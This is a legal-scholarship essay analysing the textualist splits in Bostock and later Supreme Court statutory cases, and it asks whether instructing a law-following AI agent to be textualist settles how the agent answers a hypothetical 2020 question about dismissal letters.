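Even after choosing which year's meaning to apply, a judge has to decide what kind of meaning to look for. Linguists distinguish a word's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its intension, the concept that determines what belongs in the set. Alito asked about extension when he imagined how Americans in 1964 would have applied the new law to a gay employee. Gorsuch asked about intension, the principle the words expressed. Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia prefer Gorsuch's question for old statutes, and they point out that the conservative originalist Robert Bork defended *Brown v. Board of Education* in much the same way. Bork argued that the people who ratified the Fourteenth Amendment wrote equality into the text without understanding that equality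 was inconsistent with segregation.

Their account of the choice between ordinary and technical meaning is less convincing. They write that all the textualists who wrote opinions in *Bostock* accepted that "because of" means but-for causation, but in the passage they cite, Alito applies the "motivating factor" standard. More accurately, neither dissenter thought the case depended on the causal test.

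Twelve independent yes-or-no choices would allow 4,096 (2^12) versions of textualism. The real number is smaller because the choices are not independent. A judge who relies on the 1991 amendment can hardly insist on reading the statute as of 1964. Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia observe that reading whole phrases tends to produce narrower meanings than reading separate words, so the choice between phrases and words overlaps with the choice between narrow and broad meanings. If each of these pairs were a single choice, the count would fall to 1,024. Some choices also never come up in a given case, and some combinations would have no defenders. On the other hand, many of the choices have more than two options. A judge choosing a dictionary, for example, has many to pick from, since the Court has cited dozens since 2010, many in several editions.

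The number of possible combinations matters less than whether certain choices usually go together. If judges who read whole phrases always consulted social context as well, and judges who read separate words never did, Grove's two camps would describe textualists well. In *Bostock* the choices are only loosely linked, since Alito and Kavanaugh match in three rows of the table and differ in the other four. The table is coarse and describes only one case, but it suggests that the judges grouped under "flexible textualism" agree about less than the label implies.

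### Two things textualists want

Jeffrey Pojanowski, a law professor at Notre Dame, divides the justices the same way Grove does but explains the division differently. In *Faces of Formalism*, he starts from the premise that textualists and originalists want to constrain judges, and he describes two ways to do so. What he calls the formalism of authority binds judges to a lawmaker's past choice, while the formalism of method gives them a simple and predictable procedure that requires few judgment calls.

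Textualists, Scalia among them, usually promise both a simple procedure for judges and fidelity to what lawmakers chose. Often they can provide both, because the obvious reading of a statute is usually the one lawmakers chose. But sometimes a judge can discover what lawmakers chose only through difficult historical work that no rule can guide, and sometimes a simple procedure leads to an answer they did not choose.

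Pojanowski places Gorsuch on the side of method and the dissenters on the side of authority. This distinction explains the accusations in *Bostock* better than the other accounts do. A judge who wants a predictable procedure sees Alito's long inquiry into the America of 1964 as a search for unwritten purposes, while a judge who wants fidelity to the lawmakers sees Gorsuch's sparse reading as updating the law, because it departs from what they enacted. Each side can therefore be sincere about its own approach and still think the other is cheating.

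Other theorists have taken method much further than Gorsuch did. Adrian Vermeule once argued that judges should read only the clause at issue and ignore the rest of the statute, because they have too little time and expertise to do better. Frederick Schauer proposed reading old laws in their present-day sense, so that the people who must obey them can understand them. *Faces of Formalism* suggests that someone who cared only about ease and predictability might let a government-approved app issue binding interpretations. Gorsuch accepts none of these proposals, since he claims to follow the statute's 1964 meaning, so he belongs under method only by comparison with the dissenters.

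Pojanowski thinks authority should come first. He argues that simplicity can defeat itself, because judges who read words with hardly any context may find them ambiguous and then have to complete the law with their own choice. The dispute over comparators seems to support this. He also argues that a text binds people only because someone with the authority to make law enacted it. Even the most mechanical reader treats Title VII differently from a novel, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning Congress. This argument draws on a view from the natural law tradition that a community needs someone to choose among the many reasonable ways to order its affairs. He describes his case as a sketch and would still give weight to notice and clarity.

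However, giving priority to authority does not settle *Bostock* for the dissenters. Congress chose to protect "any individual" and chose not to write "solely because of". A judge trying to be faithful to those choices could conclude that Congress enacted a broad principle that courts must apply wherever it leads. Pojanowski accepts that lawmakers sometimes enact such principles. To side with Alito, the judge would need to show that Congress chose something narrower, which is the point in dispute.

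Textualists also face a puzzle about whose choice they are following. Many deny that a legislature has any shared intention beyond enacting the text, but the hypothetical reader they consult instead has no authority to make law. Pojanowski raises this difficulty himself and does not claim to have solved it.

Kavanaugh also fits badly among the justices who put authority first. He wanted citizens to be able to learn the law by reading it, and *Faces of Formalism* counts that kind of notice among the values of method. Much of his evidence also came from decades after 1964, which would be odd if he cared mainly about recovering a choice Congress made that year. Alito is a much clearer example of the authority-first approach.

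### Whether closer reading produces firmer rules

Grove's argument assumes that judges who keep close to the text have less discretion. James Macleod, whose surveys tested how people understand "because of", disputes this in *Standard Textualism* (2026). Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Scalia wanted textualism to produce rules. Macleod argues that the more strictly the present Court bases its interpretations on the text, "the more standard-like the resulting legal content" (quoted in *Faces of Formalism*). Ordinary language is usually vague at the edges, so a court that follows it closely produces vague law. In 2022, for example, the Court interpreted the word "occasions" in a sentencing law as calling for a test that weighs several factors. Macleod adds that judges who also draw on sources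 outside the text may produce firmer rules.

*Bostock* gives this thesis some support. The most rule-like part of Gorsuch's opinion is the but-for test, which he took from the Court's earlier decisions. Most of Macleod's respondents seemed to have in mind a "substantial factor" test, which is a standard. If Gorsuch had kept to ordinary usage, he would probably have had a vaguer test and more discretion in applying it.

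This damages Grove's argument more than Gorsuch's. Gorsuch can say that precedent is part of the law and he was right to follow it. But if precedent is what makes his opinion algorithmic, the opinion does not show that close attention to a statute's words restrains a judge. One could still defend formalistic textualism as the most accurate way to read statutes, but that is a different argument from the one about legitimacy.

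### One method, badly applied

The justices' own view that they share one method is defensible despite these classifications. In all three opinions, the justices sought the statute's ordinary meaning, and Gorsuch accepted two of Kavanaugh's three premises. Their disagreement alone does not show that they used different methods. People who share a difficult method often disagree about what it yields, just as two people can add the same column of figures and get different totals.

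The legal scholar Stephen Sachs, in a defense of originalism that *Faces of Formalism* quotes, separates the standard that makes a legal answer correct from the procedure a judge uses to find it. An approach can be right about what the law is and still be hard to carry out. The three *Bostock* opinions plainly shared a standard, which was what the statute's words conveyed to the public at enactment. Whether they shared a method depends on whether "method" refers to that standard or to the steps for meeting it.

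William Baude, who has often written with Sachs, also treats textualism as having a single core. In a Volokh Conspiracy post, *Beyond Textualism? on SSRN*, he says his lecture *Beyond Textualism?* is about textualism's core insight and how to extend it to cases where the text is silent. *Faces of Formalism* lists him among the scholars who look past the enacted text to unwritten law. He and Sachs have argued that American law already includes unwritten rules of interpretation. If it does, those rules might determine when a court may consult social context. The question of whether Gorsuch or Alito misapplied textualism could then have a definite legal answer, though the justices would first have to agree on what the rules are.

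Courts can create such rules for themselves. In 1993, Oregon's supreme court adopted a textualist sequence of steps and treated it as binding precedent. Judges were to consider legislative history only if the text was ambiguous. The state legislature later told courts to give that history more weight, and in 2009 the court dropped the ambiguity requirement, as *Faces of Formalism* recounts. Until then, a colleague could prove that a judge had erred by considering legislative history before finding the text ambiguous.

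The US Supreme Court has no comparable ranking. Scalia and Garner's treatise lists 57 canons, but some of them conflict, and *Textualism's Defining Moment* finds no higher rules that determine which canon prevails. Doerfler (2022), in *Late-Stage Textualism*, recalls that an earlier generation of legal thinkers regarded the canons as mostly a pretext after Karl Llewellyn showed that they contradicted one another. If two canons conflict and nothing ranks them, a judge who cites one of them has made a choice without explaining it.

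Scalia and Garner, two of textualism's leading authorities, used a ban on vehicles in the park as an example meant to show that textualism gives different people the same answer. They found the dictionary definitions of "vehicle" too broad and wrote their own, "sizable wheeled conveyance". Their definition is sensible, but Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia doubt that many other readers would have come up with it.

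### How to tell the difference

A misapplication is a mistake that a judge would have to admit on his or her own premises, and *Bostock* contains several. Kavanaugh dropped the word "individual" from the statutory phrase, though every textualist agrees that judges must read the words Congress enacted. Gorsuch promised to follow the public's understanding of the words but relied on precedent for "because of". Alito treated 1964 as the only date that mattered for the statute's meaning, yet framed the case around a test that Congress added in 1991. These mistakes weaken the opinions, but correcting all of them would probably not have changed any votes.

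The dispute over social context is different because the two sides share no premise that would settle it. Alito thought judges must always consult that context, while Gorsuch thought they should do so only when the text is unclear. Textualists have no agreed test for how clear a text must be before a judge stops looking beyond it. *Textualism's Defining Moment* notes that Kavanaugh, before he joined the Court, argued that judges' rulings on whether a text is clear too often hinder neutral and predictable interpretation. It is fair to speak of different methods here, and also in the dispute over whether "because of" has its legal or its everyday sense.

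Both of Grove's methods, formalistic and flexible textualism, leave open the choice of comparator. A formalistic textualist can hold sexual orientation constant, as Alito did in the part of his dissent that argued from the text alone. Eidelson's argument about how readers understand legislation would allow a flexible textualist to hold constant the sex to which the employee is attracted. The justices therefore could not resolve this disagreement by applying a method more carefully or by agreeing on one of the two.

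Calling textualism "several methods" also suggests that each judge has one and should keep to it even when it leads to an unwelcome result. Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia's main objection to Grove is that the justices do not do this. They describe several modes of textualist analysis. These include one that concentrates on the conventional meaning of a few key words, one that also weighs precedent, agency practice and legislative evidence, and one that starts from constitutional or statutory values and makes the government meet a higher burden. In their view, all of the Court's textualists move from one mode to another.

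Thomas and Scalia each changed their approach between cases. In a 2004 dissent, Thomas wrote that the Court had "never sanctioned" using social history to interpret statutes, but in *Bostock* he joined Alito's dissent, which depends on it. In a 1995 case about endangered species, Scalia warned against assuming that a statute's definition of a word is all that matters. In a 2014 case, the majority held that a woman who smeared an arsenic-based chemical on her neighbor's door and mailbox had not used a "chemical weapon" in the ordinary sense. Scalia objected that the ordinary meaning was irrelevant because the statute defined the term.

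*Textualism's Defining Moment* also claims that Scalia was textualism's only voice for almost a generation, but its own examples are evidence against this. In *Smith*, the 1993 case about trading a gun for cocaine, Thomas and Chief Justice William Rehnquist, whom the article also counts as textualists, joined the majority's broad reading of "uses a firearm" over Scalia's dissent. Such divisions existed before *Bostock* made them famous. *Progressive Textualism* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) concludes that a general commitment to the text guarantees neither uniform results nor a consistent theory.

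Examples of inconsistency do not establish its cause. A justice who reads definitions strictly in one case and loosely in another may be choosing whichever approach gives the preferred result, or may think the two statutes call for different readings. Thomas may have changed his mind in 16 years. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether the same justices make the same choices across many cases, especially cases where their usual method favors the side they would not be expected to support.

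## Whether the same split recurs in later Supreme Court cases

If Gorsuch habitually builds meaning from separate words, and Kavanaugh and Alito habitually read whole phrases against their background, those habits should predict their votes in new cases. They did in the first good test, less than a year after *Bostock*, but they predicted less well in later ones. In the 2026 case on President Trump's tariffs, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh were on opposite sides again, but each supported the kind of argument he had rejected in *Bostock*.

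The Court's membership changed after Bostock. Amy Coney Barrett, a textualist who once clerked for Scalia, replaced Ginsburg in October 2020, and Ketanji Brown Jackson replaced Breyer in 2022.

### One notice or two documents

The Supreme Court's decision in *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021) depended largely on the word "a". Immigrants without permanent status can ask to avoid deportation if, among other conditions, they have been in the United States continuously for ten years. Under a 1996 law the clock stops when the government serves "a notice to appear", which must include the charges and the time and place of the hearing. Agusto Niz-Chavez had been in the country for about eight years when the government sent him the charges in one document and, two months later, the time and place in another. He argued that the clock had not stopped, because two partial documents are not "a notice".

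Gorsuch agreed, writing for six justices. He reasoned that English speakers put "a" before things they can count, such as manuscripts, but not before abstractions such as cowardice. "Notice" can be either, so the "a" suggests that Congress meant a single document. He added that other papers that begin a case, such as indictments, come as a single document. An earlier version of the law had let the government give the time and place "in the order to show cause or otherwise", and Congress had dropped "or otherwise".

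Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Roberts and Alito. "Ordinary meaning and literal meaning are two different things", he wrote, citing *McBoyle* and Scalia's remark about literalists, as he had in *Bostock*. He argued that someone who sends a résumé now and references later has still submitted "a job application". He also thought the majority's reading led to absurd results. For example, the clock would stop if both documents came in one envelope, but not if they came in separate envelopes on the same day. Gorsuch replied that the majority was not aiming for a "literal" interpretation either.

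The word "literal" describes this dispute no better than it described *Bostock*. Both justices accepted that "a" sometimes allows delivery in installments and sometimes does not. Someone who buys "a car", for example, does not expect the chassis today and the wheels next week. They disagreed about whether a notice is more like an indictment or a job application, and the word "a" cannot settle that. Kavanaugh's leading argument was quite formal. He pointed out that the statute defines a notice to appear as "written notice", and that written notice can come in parts. Gorsuch answered that the "a" falls outside the quotation marks around the defined term, so a reader who substitutes the definition still gets "a" written notice.

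The two authors voted as their *Bostock* opinions would suggest, but Thomas and Roberts switched sides. Thomas, who had joined Alito's dissent in *Bostock*, joined Gorsuch this time, and Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch in *Bostock*, voted against him.

The justices returned to these notices three years later, in *Campos-Chaves v. Garland* (2024). An immigration judge can order the removal of someone who misses a hearing if the government gave notice "in accordance with paragraph (1) or (2)". Paragraph (1) covers the original notice to appear, and paragraph (2) covers a notice that changes the time or place. The Supreme Court held that either kind is enough, because "or" is "almost always disjunctive" and the surrounding provisions support that reading. LexisNexis' *Supreme Court (5-4) on Defective NTA* lists Alito as the author, joined by Roberts, Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett. Alito, the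 main advocate of social context in *Bostock*, based much of his reading here on the word "or". Gorsuch dissented with the three liberal justices.

### Accounts, wetlands, treaties and gun kits

*Bittner v. United States* (2023) concerned a man who failed to file five annual reports on his foreign bank accounts. The maximum penalty for a non-willful violation is $10,000. The government counted one violation for every account that each report should have listed, 272 in all, and demanded $2.72 million. Bittner counted one violation per report, which came to $50,000. Gorsuch wrote the Court's opinion in favor of Bittner, and Alito and Kavanaugh voted with him. Barrett dissented, joined by Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan.

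Gorsuch argued in part that Congress had tied certain penalties for willful violations to individual accounts but had not done so for other violations. In *Bostock* he had not been persuaded by a similar argument, that Congress names sexual orientation when it wants a law to cover it. The two positions are compatible, because neighboring clauses of one statute are better evidence than laws passed decades apart. But he evidently accepts the argument that "Congress knows how to say it" in some cases and not in others.

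In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), all nine justices agreed that the Clean Water Act did not cover a couple's building lot in Idaho, but split five to four over the reason. The act covers some wetlands "adjacent" to other protected waters. Alito, joined by Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett and Roberts, limited this to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to those waters, partly because he thought a federal law needed very clear language to take over so much regulation of private land. Kavanaugh, joined by the three liberal justices, objected that "adjacent" is a wider word than "adjoining", and that a marsh behind a levee is still adjacent to the river on the other side. Kavanaugh thus defended the broad dictionary sense of a word, while Alito used context and a presumption to narrow it.

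Four weeks later, in *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), it was Gorsuch who relied on history. An 1868 treaty had given the Navajo a reservation as their "permanent home", and the tribe argued that this obliged the United States to take active steps to secure water for the reservation. Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, found no such duty in the treaty's text. Gorsuch's dissent recounted at length how the army had forced the Navajo from their land and the negotiations that let them return. He justified this by the rule that courts read treaties with tribes as the tribes would have understood them. That rule explains why he consulted social context here but not in *Bostock*. It also means that his refusal to consult it in *Bostock* reflected a view about statutes, not about language in general.

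In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court considered whether a kit of parts for building a pistol can be a "weapon" that "may readily be converted" to fire. Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, including Kavanaugh and Barrett, held that some kits qualify. Thomas and Alito dissented separately. Gorsuch relied on everyday speech, in which people often use the name of a manufactured object before it is finished, as when someone talks about an IKEA table that is still in its box.

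In *Bostock*, Gorsuch gave little weight to what a fired employee would tell a friend. In *Niz-Chavez*, he refused to accept "a mishmash of pieces with some assembly required" as a notice. These opinions can be reconciled with his opinion in *VanDerStok*, which treated some kits of gun parts as weapons. For example, a buyer gets the whole kit at once, whereas Niz-Chavez waited two months for the second document. But a lawyer who knew only that Gorsuch reads words closely could not have predicted that he would accept unassembled parts as a weapon but not separate documents as a notice.

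### The tariff case

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from all US trading partners. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who faces a serious foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The act does not mention tariffs, and in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it does not authorize them. Roberts wrote the main opinion. Kavanaugh, Alito and Thomas dissented, as they did in *Bostock*.

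This line-up is the opposite of what the two justices' methods in *Bostock* would suggest. Gorsuch's method seems to favor the President, because to "regulate" something is to control it by rule, a tariff is a rule that controls imports, and Congress's silence about a specific case does not create an exception to a general term. Kavanaugh's method seems to favor the challengers. He asked how Congress and ordinary speakers use a phrase, and put great weight on Congress's practice of naming a thing when it means to cover it.

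Roberts used that second kind of argument, and Gorsuch joined him. Roberts accepted that the definition of "regulate" is broad but wrote that people do not usually think it includes taxation. Congress has let the Securities and Exchange Commission regulate securities trading, yet the government conceded that the commission cannot tax that trading. The government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and sets limits.

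According to Roberts, Kavanaugh read "regulate" broadly and argued that a power to prohibit imports includes the lesser power to tax them. Kavanaugh also relied on a 1975 appellate decision that had interpreted the same words in an earlier statute to allow a limited tariff imposed by President Nixon. This at least resembles his reliance on lower-court rulings in *Bostock*. Roberts replied that a single decision by a specialized court does not give a phrase a settled meaning. He added that the same verb in the 1977 act also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. That is stronger textual evidence than anything Kavanaugh had in *Bostock*, so Gorsuch could consistently accept the argument in this case after rejecting it in *Bostock*.

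Gorsuch's views on unexpected applications of a statute are harder to reconcile. In *Bostock*, he wrote that an unexpected application of clear words only shows how broad they are. In *Learning Resources*, he and Barrett joined a part of Roberts's opinion in which Roberts found it "telling" that no president had used the act for tariffs in half a century. That part applies the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority.

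In a separate concurrence, Gorsuch defended the doctrine as an old legal rule about people who act on delegated power. One of his examples is an 1857 Alabama case about the town of Cahaba, whose charter let it license liquor sales and make whatever bylaws it thought necessary for good government. The town set the price of a license at $1,000 and jailed a man who sold liquor without one and did not pay his fine. "Semantically, the town's power was broad indeed", Gorsuch wrote, but the court freed the man because the charter did not expressly allow a fee so high that it amounted to a ban. Gorsuch also argued, in reply to Kagan, that tariffs fit the ordinary meaning of "regulate". He seems to think a president needs more than a statute whose words can bear the meaning the president wants. Bostock did not have to meet that standard, since he was suing an employer and not claiming a delegated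 power.

Barrett rejected this defense. She argued that the doctrine describes how a reasonable reader understands a statute, because someone who knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. She wrote that judges make policy when they give up the most natural reading because they would prefer Congress to decide. She called Gorsuch's proposal an innovation "in significant tension with textualism". The two textualists agreed on the result and both joined Roberts's opinion in full, but they disagreed about whether the doctrine helps find a statute's meaning or can override it.

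Each side also accused the other of changing its approach. Gorsuch pointed out that Kagan and her liberal colleagues had read broad statutory language generously in earlier cases on vaccination, evictions, power plants and student debt, yet read the 1977 act narrowly. Kagan replied that in each case she had considered the provision's wording, its place in the statute, and common sense about how Congress delegates power. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito had supported the major questions doctrine before but dissented from its use here. Kavanaugh would have made an exception for foreign affairs. All of these positions are defensible, but none follows from a general commitment to reading text in context.

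### Where *Bostock* stands as law

*Bostock* remains the law for employment, so a law-following agent that advises employers can treat its holding as settled. It is less clear how far the decision's reasoning extends to other laws.

In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Court upheld a Tennessee law that bans treating minors' gender dysphoria with puberty blockers or hormones. Roberts wrote that the Court had not yet considered whether *Bostock*'s reasoning applies outside Title VII and did not need to, because the challengers would lose even if it did. He argued that if a transgender boy who wants testosterone had his sex changed from female to male, the law would still forbid the treatment, because he would have none of the diagnoses for which Tennessee allows it.

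United States v. Skrmetti raised the same question as Bostock about what to hold constant when changing a person's sex in the comparison. Roberts changed the patient's sex and held constant the absence of a qualifying diagnosis. The challengers wanted to hold constant the wish to develop a typically male body, because Tennessee would let doctors treat some boys for that purpose but no girls. Gender dysphoria, like same-sex attraction, is partly defined by the person's own sex. Gorsuch joined Roberts's opinion without explaining how it fits with his opinion in Bostock.

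A year later, in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), which also resolved *Little v. Hecox*, the Supreme Court upheld laws in West Virginia and Idaho that limit girls' and women's school sports teams to "biological females". B. P. J., a transgender girl, relied on both the Constitution and Title IX, a 1972 law that bars federally funded schools from discriminating "on the basis of sex". Lindsay Hecox, a transgender college student in Idaho, relied only on the Constitution. Kavanaugh wrote for six justices, including Gorsuch. He held that "sex" in Title IX refers to biological sex, and that regulations from 1975 expressly allow "separate teams for members of each sex". He called *Bostock* "not relevant" to the very different context of sports.

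Gorsuch wrote a concurrence to explain that *Bostock* supports the result. He divided the statutory phrase into two parts. In *Bostock*, the Court decided when an employer acts "because of" sex. It did not have to decide what counts as discrimination, since nobody doubted that firing a person because of sex qualifies. West Virginia excluded B. P. J. because of her sex, but Congress and the regulations treat separate teams as lawful, so the exclusion is not discrimination under Title IX.

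Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result under Title IX and gave nearly the same account of *Bostock*. She reasoned that B. P. J. could have joined the girls' team if her sex identified at birth had been female, so sex was a but-for cause. Whether the law permits that distinction is a separate question, and Sotomayor added that it often does not. For example, a school that expelled students for being transgender would be discriminating because of sex under *Bostock*, and Title IX contains no exception for that.

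Four justices, one short of a majority, have therefore indicated that *Bostock*'s account of causation carries over to Title IX, although Gorsuch was guarded, writing that "on the basis of" is "perhaps" a synonym for "because of". Gorsuch also wrote that, because Congress enacted Title IX under its spending power, schools are bound only by conditions that Congress states "clearly and unambiguously", a requirement he had not needed to apply in *Bostock*. An application of Title IX that nobody foresaw will be hard to justify under that test.

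Kavanaugh's constitutional analysis includes a remark that is hard to reconcile with *Bostock*. He imagined a school that lets boys and girls play on the same team but bars all transgender students. He wrote that this rule would classify students by transgender status and "presumably" not by biological sex. Gorsuch had reasoned in *Bostock* that nobody can treat a person worse for being transgender without relying in part on that person's sex. The two statements concern different laws, and Kavanaugh's was not necessary to the decision. But Gorsuch joined the opinion, and lawyers who want to confine *Bostock* to employment will surely quote the remark.

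The justices did not decide whether schools may choose to let transgender girls play on girls' teams. Jackson, writing for herself, doubted that "sex" in Title IX means only sex assigned at birth. B. P. J. had conceded that it does, as the employees did in *Bostock*, so in both cases the justices did not have to hear a full argument about the word's meaning.

### Habits and choices

The table shows whether four other textualists agreed with Gorsuch about the disputed words. For *B. P. J.*, it covers only Title IX. For *Sackett*, it covers only the meaning of the statute, since the result was unanimous. The table omits *Skrmetti* because that case was about the Constitution.

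| Case | Disputed words | Alito | Kavanaugh | Thomas | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bostock* (2020) | "because of ... sex" | No | No | No | Not yet on the Court |
| *Niz-Chavez* (2021) | "a notice to appear" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Bittner* (2023) | "violation" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Sackett* (2023) | "adjacent" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Navajo Nation* (2023) | "permanent home" | No | No | No | No |
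| *Campos-Chaves* (2024) | "paragraph (1) or (2)" | No | No | No | No |
| *VanDerStok* (2025) | "weapon" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | "regulate ... importation" | No | No | No | Yes |
| *B. P. J.* (2026) | "on the basis of sex" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alito, Kavanaugh and Thomas each agreed with Gorsuch in three of the eight later cases, but no two of them agreed with him in the same three. If textualists were split into two stable camps, the records of these *Bostock* dissenters should be more alike.

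A cruder predictor, whether the justice tends to side with the government, works better. Gorsuch voted against the government in six of the eight later cases, all except *B. P. J.* and *VanDerStok*. Kavanaugh voted for the government in six, all except *Bittner* and *Sackett*. The pattern isn't simply partisan, because Kavanaugh sided with both the Biden and Trump administrations. It also fits what the justices wrote in *Niz-Chavez*. Gorsuch ended his opinion by observing that "words are how the law constrains power", while Kavanaugh, dissenting, dwelt on why officials might not know a hearing date when they bring charges.

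These cases attracted attention because textualists disagreed, so the counts don't measure how often they disagree in general. Many statutory cases are unanimous. Krishnakumar's research on the tools that justices cite covers far more opinions and is better suited to measuring habits. Even a large count, though, could show that Gorsuch cites dictionaries more often than Kavanaugh does, but not whether a dictionary persuaded him or supported a view he had already reached.

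Some of the justices' habits look stable. Kavanaugh distinguished literal from ordinary meaning in both 2020 and 2021, with the same citations, and he regularly asks how a reading would work in practice. Gorsuch draws large conclusions from small words and gives little weight to the government's convenience. These habits affect how the justices argue more reliably than which reading wins. Each justice varied from case to case on whether to read a word broadly, what to infer from Congress's silence, and whether surprise counts against a reading.

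These choices may still be sincere. Gorsuch gave a legal reason for most of his departures from the approach he took in *Bostock*: treaties are read as the tribes understood them, delegations of power require clear words, and so do conditions on federal money. But these reasons come from views about who should hold power and on what terms, not from a theory of how readers understand English. A lawyer preparing to argue before him would learn more from considering who is claiming power over whom than from considering whether he is a formalistic textualist.

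## Why telling an agent to be textualist does not settle its answer

A lawyer who argues before Gorsuch can study his past votes, but the developer of a law-following agent has to decide in advance how the agent will read statutes it has not yet encountered. Telling the agent to read them as a textualist does is an incomplete instruction. In *Bostock*, three justices tried to read one sentence of Title VII that way and reached two different answers.

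### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they serve, especially when the agents exercise government power. They define an agent as a system that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are merely loyal, which might commit extortion as readily as they would do an ordinary task.

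Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because current systems can read statutes and cases in ordinary language. That makes the agent far more flexible, but it also means the agent must interpret Title VII itself, instead of following an interpretation that a programmer has already written into code.

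They prefer law to moral values as a constraint because elected legislatures made it, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about it. But they acknowledge "considerable disagreement about the content of law and the proper forms of legal reasoning". Their research agenda includes the question of how an agent should reason when the law is unclear, and they weigh two answers. The agent could rely on its own judgment, which might lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions". Or it could predict what a court would decide, as federal judges do when a case depends on an unsettled point of state law.

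Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, come closer to naming a method. They list the decisions a designer has to make, including which country's law the agent should follow and how it should interpret that law. For interpretation they offer two groups of options, "Textualism, originalism, formalism" and "Purposivism, intentionalism", and do not choose between them. They also describe theories like textualism as tools that "constrain the construction of meaning", but call them only a partial solution to the ambiguity of law.

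More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI (LFAI) at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) asks, "Should an LFAI be a textualist or a purposivist?" It doesn't answer, but it warns that designers will have to make such choices explicitly and be comfortable with machines carrying them out on a large scale. The warning is sound, but the question wrongly suggests that a developer need only pick one of the two.

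### The argument in four steps

*Bostock* gives a reason to doubt that, which one can set out as follows.

1. An instruction to be a textualist commits an agent only to what all textualists share. It must follow the enacted words in the sense they had for the public at enactment, and leave aside legislators' private aims and the merits of the policy.
2. These commitments do not fix whether to read single words or whole phrases, whether "because of" has its legal or its everyday sense, which comparator to use, whether to consult social context, or how unclear a text must be before the agent looks beyond it.
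3. In *Bostock*, where the parties agreed on why the employers had acted, different choices on these points led to opposite answers.
4. An agent that answers the question in *Bostock* therefore relies on something besides the instruction, such as its training, its developer's other instructions, the wording of the prompt or a court's ruling.

The first step uses a minimal definition of textualism, and someone could use a more specific one. If "textualist" meant what Grove calls a formalistic textualist, for example, the agent would have more guidance about social context. But that definition would exclude Alito, and a developer who intended it would have to specify it.

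The fourth step does not assume that the agent consciously picks a comparator. A language model may produce an answer that fits Gorsuch's reading without considering Alito's. Kolt and colleagues list the places where a designer can influence such a system, including its training texts, the written specification that guides its later training, the operator's prompt, and the databases it can search. Any of these could sway the answer, by design or by accident. For instance, a model trained mostly on opinions from before 2017 would have learned from many rulings against gay employees and hardly any in their favor.

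Learning from textualist judges would not reliably settle an agent's answer either. Lawfare notes that judicial opinions often deliberately omit some of the reasoning behind them. The majority in *Bostock* told courts to change one thing at a time but never gave a general rule for what counts as one thing.

This argument is about how much a developer settles by telling an agent to be textualist. The law may still have had an answer, and one of the justices may have been right about it.

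### A dismissal policy in May 2020

A hypothetical private company in Georgia has a draft handbook that says it will dismiss any employee, man or woman, who it learns is gay. In May 2020, the personnel manager asks the company's AI agent whether Title VII allows this and tells it to write the dismissal letters if so. The developer has told the agent to obey federal law and to read statutes as a textualist. This example leaves aside state law and court rulings for now.

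The table shows how the question is answered under the choices that each justice would make in his opinion a month later, and under two variants that change a single choice.

| Choices | Is the policy lawful? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch's | No | The company would keep a woman who is attracted to men |
| Gorsuch's, but holding orientation constant | Yes | The company would also dismiss a lesbian |
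| Alito's | Yes | The company would also dismiss a lesbian, and readers in 1964 would have expected no protection |
| Kavanaugh's | Yes | English speakers treat the two kinds of discrimination as distinct |
| Kavanaugh's, but asking ordinary readers to apply the words | Probably not | Small majorities in two surveys say the employer fired a gay man because of his sex |

In the second row, the agent agrees with Gorsuch about almost everything. It reads the words one at a time, gives "because of" its legal sense and ignores the norms of 1964, but it still writes the letters. In the last row, the agent accepts Kavanaugh's principle that courts should follow ordinary rather than literal meaning, and it probably refuses. A developer who specified formalistic or flexible textualism would not know which answer to expect.

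The answer also depends on how readily the agent finds ambiguity. An agent that sees that the first two rows rest on the same statutory words might conclude that the text is unclear. It would then turn to the social context of 1964 and could reach Alito's conclusion. An agent slower to find ambiguity would settle on one comparator without considering that context.

A careful human lawyer would probably have advised the manager to wait instead of answering yes or no, because the courts of appeals disagreed and the Supreme Court, which had heard argument, was due to decide within weeks. An agent could give the same advice without any theory of interpretation. But the manager has also asked for the letters, so the agent must decide whether to write them. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent should refuse every action it predicts may be unlawful, so a developer has to decide how much legal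 risk is too much. In May 2020, refusing would have meant only a short delay until the Court ruled. Ten years earlier, the same caution would have meant refusing indefinitely to carry out a policy that every federal appeals court to consider the question had allowed.

They also want a way to distinguish an agent that tries in good faith to interpret the law from one that merely rationalizes. This case shows how hard that could be, because an agent inclined to please the manager could adopt the reading in any of the three rows that permit the policy, and serious judges or scholars would defend each one.

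### The same question in July

The Supreme Court decided *Bostock* on June 15. If the manager asks again in July, the answer in every row of the table is that the policy is unlawful, provided the agent follows the Court's precedents.

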